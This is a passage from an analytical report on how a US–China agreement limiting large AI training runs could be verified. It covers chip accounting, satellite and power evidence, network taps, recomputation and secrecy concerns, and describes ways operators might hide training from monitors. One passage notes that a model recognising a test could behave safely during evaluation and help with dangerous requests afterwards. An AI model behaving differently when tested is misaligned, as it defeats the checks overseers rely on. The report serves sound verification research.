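Recent US export rules would help a monitor count some of the chips. Since January 2026 the United States has reviewed exports of H200s to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, and it requires independent testing of the chips in the United States before export, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter must also describe how the buyer checks its own customers, and name certain foreign customers, including Chinese ones, who will use the chips remotely,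 according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A monitor with these files would have a fairly good list of the H200s that China bought openly.

The monitor would know much less about chips that arrived by other routes. Quartz (2026) described concerns that Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued guidance telling exporters that they need a licence to supply such chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips stay abroad (BIS, 2026). If a company gave a false buyer or destination, the sales record would mislead the monitor.

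Under the agreement, China would therefore have to declare chips that the United States thinks China should never have had. A Chinese company that declared them honestly would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers, and would probably lose those suppliers. An amnesty for chips declared in the first few months would make honest declarations much more likely. Washington might find an amnesty hard to accept, because it would be forgiving smuggling it has spent years trying to stop.

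Without good records, a monitor would have to investigate to find the older chips. Scher and colleagues would combine compulsory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity data, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and the work of intelligence agencies. This would find many of the missing chips, but nobody could say with confidence what share. The problem would shrink over time, because old chips wear out and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In the first years of the agreement, though, unregistered chips could be the easiest to use for a secret run.

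### Rented chips bring in other countries

The agreement would also have to cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade article relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, put the foreign computing power China can use remotely at about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s could complete a run at the threshold every 29 days.

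The forecast came out in October, before the United States changed its rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, though it exempts many sales to American companies there. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country.

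The rule could produce useful records for a monitor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the US government could not know how China was using computing power unless cloud companies had to identify their customers. Applications for the new licences should reveal some of those customers. But the information goes to Washington, not to a neutral body, and its purpose is to deny China computing power. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to rent through intermediaries, which would make the customer records less reliable. The rule also doesn't track Huawei chips in foreign data centres.

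Host countries such as Malaysia or Brazil might reasonably ask why they should admit inspectors for a deal between two other governments. The United States and China could forbid their own companies to carry out runs above the threshold in any country that does not admit the monitor. Host countries that wanted the business would then have a reason to cooperate. The same rule would cover American companies' data centres abroad, though someone would still have to detect violations.

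### Asking to see a chip

Inspectors could not examine millions of chips, but they could learn a lot from a few hundred. The reasoning is the same as for the nuclear inspectors' cans. If a fraction *f* of the servers on a list are misdeclared, perhaps because they are missing or contain different chips, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

If 1 percent of the servers are misdeclared, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That chance is nearly the same whether the list has 60,000 servers or 600,000.

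A cheat would probably leave the hidden chips off the list, so sampling from the list would not find them. The monitor should instead pick serial numbers from the factories' records and ask the responsible government to show it those chips. Baker and colleagues similarly propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

This would be very effective against a large diversion. In the earlier example, a country with five million chips would have to hide about 290,000 of them, or 5.8 percent, to finish a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days. If the monitor asked to see only 50 chips chosen at random, there would be a 95 percent chance that they included one the government could not safely produce. For the same chance of detecting a run of 10^26 operations, which needs a tenth as many chips, the monitor would have to request about 520 chips, and for 10^25 about 5,200.

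Honest owners also lose track of chips. Suppose 2 percent of the chips broke and were scrapped without proper records. Fifty requests would then turn up at least one missing chip 64 percent of the time, even in a country that had hidden nothing. The monitor would therefore have to estimate how many chips were missing rather than treat the first one as proof of cheating. Out of 1,000 requests, it would expect about 20 missing chips from the honest country and 78 from one that had also hidden enough for a run at the threshold, and that gap is too large to be chance. If the country had hidden only enough for a run of 10^26, the expected number would be 26, which the monitor could not tell apart from chance variation. Better scrap records would therefore improve detection as much as extra inspections.

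A host could also try to bring a hidden chip back long enough to show it. Inspectors would make this harder by asking to see many chips at different sites at once, with little notice, and by watching the exits with cameras that reveal tampering. Each chip would also need an identity that nobody could copy onto another chip. A printed serial number would not be enough, but Scher and Thiergart note that some chips, including the H100, can sign messages with a secret digital key built into them.

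A monitor could use the same key to check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server would send the chip a random message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the key could put it in a different device and reply from there. Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years away. Physical inspection is slower but needs no new technology.

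### What a hidden site would look like from outside

Each chip at a hidden site would draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server and the cooling. The 290,000 chips needed for a 100-day run at the threshold would draw about 400 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates 1,000 megawatts with the electricity use of around a million US homes.

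| Size of run | Chips for 100 days | Power | US homes using as much | Evidence visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 400 MW | 400,000 | A very large site with its own substation and rows of cooling equipment |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 MW | 40,000 | One large building, which analysts could examine if they knew where to look |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 MW | 4,000 | Almost nothing, since the chips would fit inside an ordinary data centre |

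Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is the best sign of a data centre visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes studying data centres with commercial satellite pictures and public documents. Its researchers look for a combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

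The method can also produce large errors. The researchers first estimated 1,500 megawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. That would be accurate enough to identify a very large data centre, but not to tell whether it held 290,000 chips or 350,000.

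Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what analysts can learn about a Chinese site without entering it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. Three buildings were running by August 2026. Analysts could tell partly from the coloured "ghosts" that the cooling fans left in pictures, a sign that the fans were turning. One zone of the campus had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips.

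Their estimate of the computing power is much less certain. Cottier and Bye combined the cooling capacity with Huawei's estimated chip sales to get the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each H100, a run of 10^27 operations at Horinger would take about a year on the central estimate, about seven months at the top of the range and more than two years at the bottom. The satellite estimate also depends on the chip accounts being roughly right, because it assumes that the buildings contain Huawei's chips. If they contained smuggled Nvidia chips, which do more work for the same power, the estimate would be too low.

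Horinger was also easy to find, since construction began with an official ceremony. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports or existing databases, and then studies the pictures. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. It warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, a category that includes a 40-megawatt site running 29,000 chips. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but they would be looking for a site that somebody was deliberately hiding, while Epoch AI's figures come from an industry that mostly advertises its buildings.

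A monitor would at least have time to spot a new site. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the largest projects take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Regular pictures of the same areas should reveal such a project before any training starts, but they would give far less warning if a government moved chips into a building that already had power and cooling.

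Electricity records could help with existing buildings. A grid operator would know about a customer drawing 400 megawatts, and a monitor with access to the operator's records could ask what the customer was doing. A customer drawing 40 megawatts would be harder to pick out among ordinary factories, and one drawing 4 megawatts would hardly stand out. A site with its own power station might not appear in the grid's records. Thermal images, which Epoch AI sometimes takes with drones, can show that equipment is running, but not whether the heat comes from AI chips. A monitor would also need the host's permission to fly drones.

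Hidden data centres are harder to find if a government divides the work among many sites. A run of 10^27 operations over 100 linked sites would need only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts at each. Coordinating so many sites would be difficult and would waste some computing power, but Scher and Thiergart think a government could afford a secret run that cost 30 percent more than an ordinary one. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so many existing sites could hold a cluster of this size. They think satellites and similar methods may find sites with more than 50,000 chips but should not be the main protection against secret ones.

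Training runs will also become harder to detect by satellite because they will need less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After four years at that rate, a run that now needs 400 megawatts would need about 62. If the governments had also lowered the threshold to 1.2 × 10^25 operations to keep up with better training methods, as in the earlier example, a run at the new threshold would need less than 1 megawatt. Satellites can support the first version of the example agreement, but a later version would have to rely almost entirely on chip records and people.

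### The people who would have to keep quiet

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

The sampling formula shows roughly why the number of people who could report a breach matters. If each of 287 people has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting one, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one person will. That falls to 25 percent if each person's chance is 0.1 percent, or to 26 percent if there are only 30 people at 1 percent each. Nobody knows the real figures, and people's decisions would not be independent, because the same fear or loyalty would affect everyone on the project. A government could also choose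 discreet staff and watch them closely.

A formal whistleblower programme would aim to make each person more likely to report breaches of the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should be able to see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false declarations. Inspectors could offer anonymity and rewards, and could meet staff regularly in person so that a meeting alone would not identify an informant. The programme would cover only breaches of the agreement, to protect other secrets. Both countries would have to change their laws, because an employee who tells a foreign inspector about a secret government project would normally risk prison. Even then, many employees might not trust that they would be protected.

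Interviews can reveal a breach that nobody intended to report. An inspector might ask several technicians separately which machines they worked on in a given week and compare the answers. Technicians who were lying would have to keep to the same story, though a small group could rehearse one. Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to an agreed list, which protects trade secrets but makes rehearsal easier. They note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

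Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the host's cooperation, by recruiting agents, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. This makes them the strongest of the human sources when a government has decided to lie. But an outside body cannot easily check what an agency tells it, and the agency may refuse to explain how it knows. A joint secretariat could accept tips from both governments, as the IAEA does from its members, and use them to decide where to send inspectors, whose own findings would serve as the evidence.

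Baker and colleagues think human sources could be ready sooner than any new monitoring hardware, but say it is unclear how reliable those sources would be. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs. If AI systems do most of the engineering, a secret run might involve only some managers and the staff who maintain the building. They raise the possibility of training these AI systems to refuse to help with breaches and to report them, though a government could remove that training, and would need people to do it.

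Human sources are most useful in combination with the other methods. Suppose that chip sampling has a 60 percent chance of exposing a particular secret run, satellites 30 percent and human sources 40 percent. If the three work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent, not far below the IAEA's goal of 90 percent. The true figure could be higher, because a government that hides its chips from satellites and inspectors has to let more people in on the secret. But a government able to defeat one method would probably be good at defeating the others, which could make the figure lower.

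## Could a monitor tell what a declared data centre is running?

A monitor that has found a country's chips still has to find out what they compute, which it can't do by walking around the data centre. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds equipment for this purpose, gives three examples of claims an operator might have to prove: that a set of chips does only inference, that the model running on the chips is the one that passed certain tests, and that a training run follows the code and data the operator declared.

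The example agreement depends mostly on the claim about inference. A company with 300,000 chips could report that it was using them all to answer customers' questions while carrying out a run at the threshold instead. Checks on code and data would help confirm the size of a declared run, and proof that a model passed its tests would matter for a guardrail on releasing models.

It is easier to prove that a chip did something than that it did nothing else. An operator can show that a model gave a certain answer by producing the answer again. To show that 300,000 chips did no training in March, the operator has to account for nearly everything they did that month.

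Baker and colleagues build their framework on the difference between declared and undeclared work. The monitor has to check that the operator really did the declared work and that this work complied with the rules. To rule out undeclared work, the monitor has to check that the known chips had no time left for it and that there are no hidden chips. If an operator truthfully declares 90 percent of its work and leaves out the rest, every check of the declared work will succeed.

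### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to get the evidence: security features inside the chips, network taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. They think each could eventually verify compliance almost independently, so a cheat who defeated one would still face the other two. In 2025 they expected all three to remain open to evasion until engineers made substantial progress.

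The chips offer the most direct evidence. Many can already provide attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of what they ran. This requires secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and preferably also confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed-off part of the machine. A chip might, for example, sign a certificate that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. To reveal undeclared work as well, the system software would have to issue a certificate for every job, and the operator would have to be unable to turn this off or delete the certificates.

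The monitor would then rely on the honesty and skill of whoever made the chip. Washington would have little reason to believe a certificate from a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia, and Beijing might suspect Nvidia of helping an American operator forge one. The security record is also mixed. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 weaknesses that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Some products, such as the iPhone, have become more secure, but manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the sale. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

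FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, adds that confidential computing gives limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine. It is also impractical for large-scale training and for running the biggest models, which take up several terabytes of memory. In an agreement between rivals, the operator has constant physical access to the machine, so attestation alone looks inadequate.

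Network taps record data traffic without relying on the chips, and the monitor can add them to existing data centres. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, distinguishes taps on traffic between a data centre and the outside world from taps on traffic inside it. A tap at the boundary captures questions, answers and files. A tap inside could also capture the numbers that chips exchange during training, but that is far more data. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware that is often proprietary or packaged together with the chips. If a link is encrypted, a tap on it records nothing useful unless the operator shares the key.

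Power sensors reveal less, but every computation uses electricity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large, fairly steady load, with thousands of chips working near their rated power for days or months. At times many chips fall idle together, and the site's power can drop towards 20 to 25 percent of its maximum within seconds, then recover just as fast. Power use during inference varies with customer demand, so it is usually more irregular.

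An operator hiding a training run would try to disguise this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies how well a monitor could still recognise it, but its power readings come from a mathematical model because the researchers had no real ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites real electrical readings from H200s, including some from training hidden inside declared inference. Even a perfect classifier would only separate training from inference. Baker and colleagues consider that too coarse to verify most rules, because a declared training run would look like an undeclared one.

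### One check from start to finish

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed procedure. It is a working draft in which Cankaya asks engineers to find mistakes, and nobody has built the whole system. Suppose a monitor uses this procedure at a site where 100,000 chips are declared as doing only inference, and also takes the power readings that Baker and colleagues propose.

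A customer's question enters the site over a cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. The operator keeps a full copy of both and notes which model and software it used. A tap on the cable computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the passing data. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter of the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the text. The taps send only these fingerprints out of the building, and the operator and the monitor both store them. If the operator later changed its records, they would no longer match the fingerprints.

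The operator may worry that the monitor's tap is a spying device, and the monitor may worry that the operator has tampered with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre and checking the same fingerprints on several processors, none of which both sides have to trust. In the working draft, a splitter in the outgoing optical fibre also lets the operator see exactly what the monitor receives. The simplest splitters are strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope, whereas chips are much harder to examine. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

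The monitor picks some fingerprints at random, perhaps the next day or a year later. The operator then has to feed the original data into a small, isolated computing cluster at the site. If the data are missing or produce a different fingerprint, the operator fails the check. Otherwise the cluster runs the declared model on the same question and compares the new answer with the recorded one, a step called recomputation. The chips running the model never receive the recorded answer, so a tampered chip could not copy it. The monitor can also run new analysis software on old records, so a cheat would have to guess in advance what that software might detect.

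Both sides have to trust the cluster, because it handles the operator's secrets and produces the monitor's evidence. Baker and colleagues would have the monitor supply and guard the computers while the operator controls what leaves the room. Cankaya would use at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the operator, one by the monitor and one by a third party, and release a verdict only if the clusters agree. Scher and Thiergart called a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

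Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the cluster unnecessary. They let an operator prove that an answer came from a certain model without showing anyone the model. The proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had made a single pass through about 2,000 word fragments. The chip could probably have done the original calculation in under a second. But the operator would have to prove only the answers the monitor picked, so a proof that takes a thousand times as much computing as the answer could still be practical.

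Random selection also limits how much work the monitor has to recompute. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the sampling formula for chips gives 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false. The monitor would need to choose records in proportion to the chip time they used, because if every record had the same chance of selection, the monitor could miss one enormous job among millions of short conversations.

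Recomputation cannot reveal work that the operator left out of its records and kept off the tapped cables. As a last step, the monitor therefore adds up how much chip time the verified work should have taken and compares the total with an estimate from the power sensors. Baker and colleagues list several signs of hidden work: the declared work took longer than it should have, the chips used more power than it required, or the detailed pattern of their power use does not match that work.

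### Honest answers that do not match

Two computers can run the same model on the same question and produce slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip does billions of such additions and may group them differently depending on how many customers it is serving. Occasionally the difference changes a word, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

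*DiFR* (2025), the method in Amodo's pilot, addresses this with a statistical test. The operator declares the model, the precision of the arithmetic and the settings, including the starting value of the random number generator that helps choose each word. The monitor runs the same input under those conditions and measures how far the recorded answer is from the expected one. It must then decide whether harmless rounding could explain the gap or the operator used a different model, less precise arithmetic or other settings.

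The monitor can choose how large a gap to tolerate. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If the test wrongly rejected one honest answer in 10,000, a million daily checks would produce about 100 false alarms. Tolerating a larger gap would reduce the false alarms but also let an operator make small undeclared changes.

Reproducing the rounding exactly may avoid most of the problem. Cankaya argues that the operator only has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated the approach on Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model, with a program that imitates the order of the chip's additions. The program is slow, and the model, with four billion parameters, is much smaller than those of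 the leading laboratories. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented another prototype that deals with rounding differences.

If this works for large models, the monitor would not need the same make of chip as the operator. That would be useful in China, where an inspector would otherwise need Huawei chips to rerun work done on Huawei chips. Imitating everything a chip does would be far too expensive, since one expert told Baker and colleagues that it would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip.

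### Rerunning part of a training run

Training is harder to check because each step starts from the result of the previous one. The operator would have to save the model's state at regular intervals and commit to a fingerprint of each saved state. The monitor could then load one of these states into the trusted cluster, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved state.

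A run at the threshold would occupy 300,000 chips for about 96 days. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, working as efficiently, would need five hours to repeat one minute of it, so in 100 days it could check about 480 one-minute slices. If they all matched, the monitor could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.6 percent of the run differed from the declaration. That is good evidence from a cluster one three-hundredth the size of the original, but saving the entire state of a huge model every minute would require an enormous amount of storage.

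*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the work further. Its system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a company to adapt a model and want to check that it did so honestly. A model processes data through a series of layers. AFTUNE groups these layers into blocks and commits to fingerprints of the numbers that pass between the blocks. The customer chooses a block and a stretch of training, and a secure processor recomputes only that part. Each check would need less computation, but two rival governments would have to replace the secure processor with something they both trusted.

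A match is not conclusive. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to invent a convincing record of training that never happened, and that the monitor would need further tests to detect one. Under the example agreement, an operator would probably do this to make chips appear busy with permitted work while they did something else. The power readings would be a useful second check, because the chips would still draw power for the hidden work.

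### What an unexplained 5 percent could hide

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Suppose that the monitor can explain 95 percent of their time. The remaining 5 percent is equivalent to 5,000 chips working for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

5,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

This is less than 2 percent of the threshold, so a government would have to combine the unexplained time at 58 such sites to hide a run of 10^27 operations. But the margin at a single site is already larger than the threshold of 1.2 × 10^25 operations that the example agreement might need after four years.

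The site could hide much more work by leaving it out of its records than by falsifying them. With 3,000 successful checks, false records might still account for 0.1 percent of the chip time, equivalent to 100 chips at this site. The unexplained 5 percent is equivalent to 5,000 chips. More recomputation would therefore help little until the monitor could measure total work more accurately.

It is difficult to tell from power readings what a data centre is running. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a test in which a server of H100s drew at most 8.4 kilowatts while training, 18 percent less than the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. A monitor that assumed a fully busy server always drew its rated power would think these servers were only 82 percent busy. At a site with 100,000 chips, it could miss the work of 18,000 of them. In the same test, power use also changed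 significantly with the amount of data the server processed at once. The monitor would have to measure how much power each type of server uses for known work before it could interpret the readings.

Measuring many sites would help if the measurement errors were unrelated. With 58 sites of equal size and a typical error of 5 percent at each, the error in the combined total would be only about 0.7 percent, small enough to detect a government hiding 5 percent at every site. But an error in the method, such as using the wrong power rating, would skew every measurement in the same direction and would not average out.

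A monitor could make the last few percent useless for training instead of trying to explain it. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to limit how much data can pass in and out of each group of chips. Inference sends text, which takes up little space, but ordinary training across many groups requires them to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, chosen here as an example, a link could carry more than two million word fragments a second at four bytes each, but a one-terabyte update would take about 28 hours.

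Each group could still train a model by itself, but 300 chips running for 100 days could perform only about 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. The unexplained time at a large site would then be much less dangerous, because the operator could not easily combine it across groups. The limit would inconvenience services that produce video, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to become less effective as training methods come to need less communication. It would be no use at a site that had declared a large training run, because the chips there have to exchange a lot of data.

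### Testing a model without handing it over

If the two governments agreed that every powerful model must pass certain tests before release, a company would not want to give the monitor its model. The monitor would also want to keep the test questions from the company, because the company could use them to train the model to pass, and some might contain classified information, for example about weapons.

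Confidential computing was partly designed for situations like this. The company and the monitor first agree on a testing program and inspect its code. The company then supplies the encrypted model and the monitor supplies the encrypted questions, and the hardware gives only the agreed program access to both. The program runs the test, releases a result as brief as "pass" or "fail", and signs it. The signature can include a fingerprint of the model. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. If the two governments did not trust the hardware, they could run the same program on the cluster they used for recomputation.

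The monitor would still have to know that the company released the same model. Recomputation would show this, because a different model's answers would not match. Attestation could also confirm it. According to FAR.AI's report, proving which model version is running is achievable with current methods and commercially useful. Customers want to know which model they are paying for, and companies want to detect tampering by their own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that links each answer to specific model weights.

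*Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two to three years by adapting hardware that cloud providers already offer. The main services had not yet done so. Amazon and Google sold secure machines but did not extend the protection to customers' requests to their AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such feature. The estimate is for companies obeying a domestic regulator, but an agreement between rival governments would need stronger protection against tampering.

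These checks prove that the released model is the one that was tested, but not that it behaves the same way after release. A model that recognises a test could refuse every dangerous request during the test and help with some of them afterwards. The signed result would be genuine and every fingerprint would match, even though the guardrail had failed. Keeping the questions secret from the company helps only a little, because the model has to read them and might still notice that they look artificial.

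The records kept for recomputation offer a partial solution. A monitor could replay real customers' requests, which would look the same to the model as they did the first time, or have software search the recorded answers for forbidden uses. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors inside the sealed cluster. Besides raising privacy concerns, random sampling would probably miss rare behaviour. If a model gave dangerous help in one answer out of 100,000, a sample of 3,000 answers would have only a 3 percent chance of including an example. Tests can look for rare behaviour by asking dangerous questions, but the model may recognise the test. A guardrail that relied on test results alone would therefore be weak, even if the monitor had perfect equipment.

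### The equipment in 2026

Much of the basic hardware already exists for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 networking devices to capture and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. A network tap for verifying a treaty would also have to compute fingerprints at full network speed and resist attack by a government. Cankaya considers fast fingerprinting mostly solved as a research problem but knows of no commercial product that does it. Engineers still need to build the system in which processors check each other's fingerprints, and then try to break it.

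Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, but its essay, written after the end of July, gives no results. A single rack would show whether the taps keep up with the traffic and whether recomputation matches honest work, but much less about finding hidden work across 100,000 chips.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team that tries to defeat the verification methods controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This arrangement is probably more useful than another demonstration by a designer, since a monitor needs to know how its equipment performs against someone trying to cheat. Amodo's essay reports no findings from these tests either. An earlier notice, Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program*, also offered researchers free space at a working data centre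 in Sunnyvale, California, but the site then had one cabinet and Lucid did not guarantee any AI chips.

The most detailed published figures are for a supporting technique, which wipes a computer's memory and proves that nothing remains. If a monitor could do this regularly and let the operator reload only approved models, a hidden training run would lose its progress each time unless the operator had secretly saved it elsewhere. To wipe the memory, the computer fills it with numbers generated from a starting value that the monitor provides. The monitor then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time to reply. A computer that had kept something else in that space would have to recalculate the missing numbers, which would take too long.

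Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then ran tests on a server with H200s. Extrapolating from these smaller machines, *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks. Wiping the disks too could take more than 24 hours, because they write slowly once their fast storage is full. A one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes in the tests, and the GB200 system has about 15 terabytes of disk storage. Amodo corrected its first published figures after finding that they left out part of a security requirement.

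A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 3 percent of an operator's computing time, which might be acceptable. A daily wipe of 24 hours would leave no time for anything else. Amodo is considering whether data centres could keep their disks separate from the trays, so that only the faster memory needed wiping. The monitor would then have to watch what the disks sent back. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

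Cankaya thinks that operators and governments would probably accept a system that cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1 percent. The 300,000 chips in the example agreement would cost a little over $9 billion, so the system would have to cost less than about $900 million, and ideally less than about $90 million. These are targets, and the pilots have not yet shown what a complete system would cost. Cankaya also wants a system that the parties could install within weeks or months, which is one reason for using existing components.

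Early monitoring would therefore have to rely on simpler evidence. Inspectors could install power meters, check which chips were connected to each other and require operators to start committing to records before a trusted cluster was ready to recompute them. Operators could store the original data for later checks, so anyone hiding a run would risk discovery once the equipment worked. This would provide some deterrence from the start, but it could not reveal a hidden run in time to warn anyone.

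Both governments would also need engineers who could examine the equipment and try to defeat it. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people largely agreed on what a first system should look like. They found that almost nobody in mainland China was working on verification for AI treaties. If that is still true when negotiations begin, Beijing will have few experts of its own to advise it on whether to admit foreign-designed devices.

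## What would monitoring give away, and can secrets be protected?

A government that lets foreign equipment into its data centres has to worry about what else the equipment might record. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this worry is the main obstacle to arms control in general. A government could always remove the other side's fear of cheating by letting it look everywhere, so Coe and Vaynman don't think that fear alone explains why arms control is rare. Governments refuse such access because it would also show inspectors where the country is weak.

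### A minimum and a maximum

The argument is easiest to follow as a condition. Let *t* be the chance that monitoring detects cheating, which rises as the monitored government grants more access. The other government needs *t* to reach some minimum before it can rely on the deal. There is also a maximum, above which the access reveals so much that the other government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if

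*t*(min) ≤ *t*(max).

The minimum rises with the temptation to cheat. The maximum falls when valuable secrets sit close to whatever the monitor has to check.

A deal can survive a leak. In the simple model of trust used earlier, a government gets 3 if both sides keep the agreement and 1 if both race. Suppose it learns things through monitoring that would be worth an extra *s* in an open race. It would do better to leave the deal only if 1 + *s* exceeded 3, so the deal could survive a leak worth less than 2, even if the other side resented it.

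Sometimes a government can do the minimum monitoring with its own satellites or spies, so the other side doesn't have to risk its secrets by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 this way, because nobody could build a battleship without foreigners hearing about it. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because they would have revealed stocks of war material so low that France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". A country with fewer working AI chips than its rivals assumed could have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

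In Iraq, the minimum monitoring needed to show compliance was probably more than the regime could safely allow. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

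*When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026, makes the argument in its title. Iraq shows how much that argument depends on verification carrying no significant risks. Better protection for secrets would therefore make a refusal easier to interpret, as well as making inspections acceptable.

Coe and Vaynman's cases come from arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but each failed negotiation had other possible causes. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have a strong case only because the inspections that would satisfy them are usually unsafe. That seems right for Iraq but is harder to show for negotiations that failed over several issues at once.

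### Where AI data centres fit

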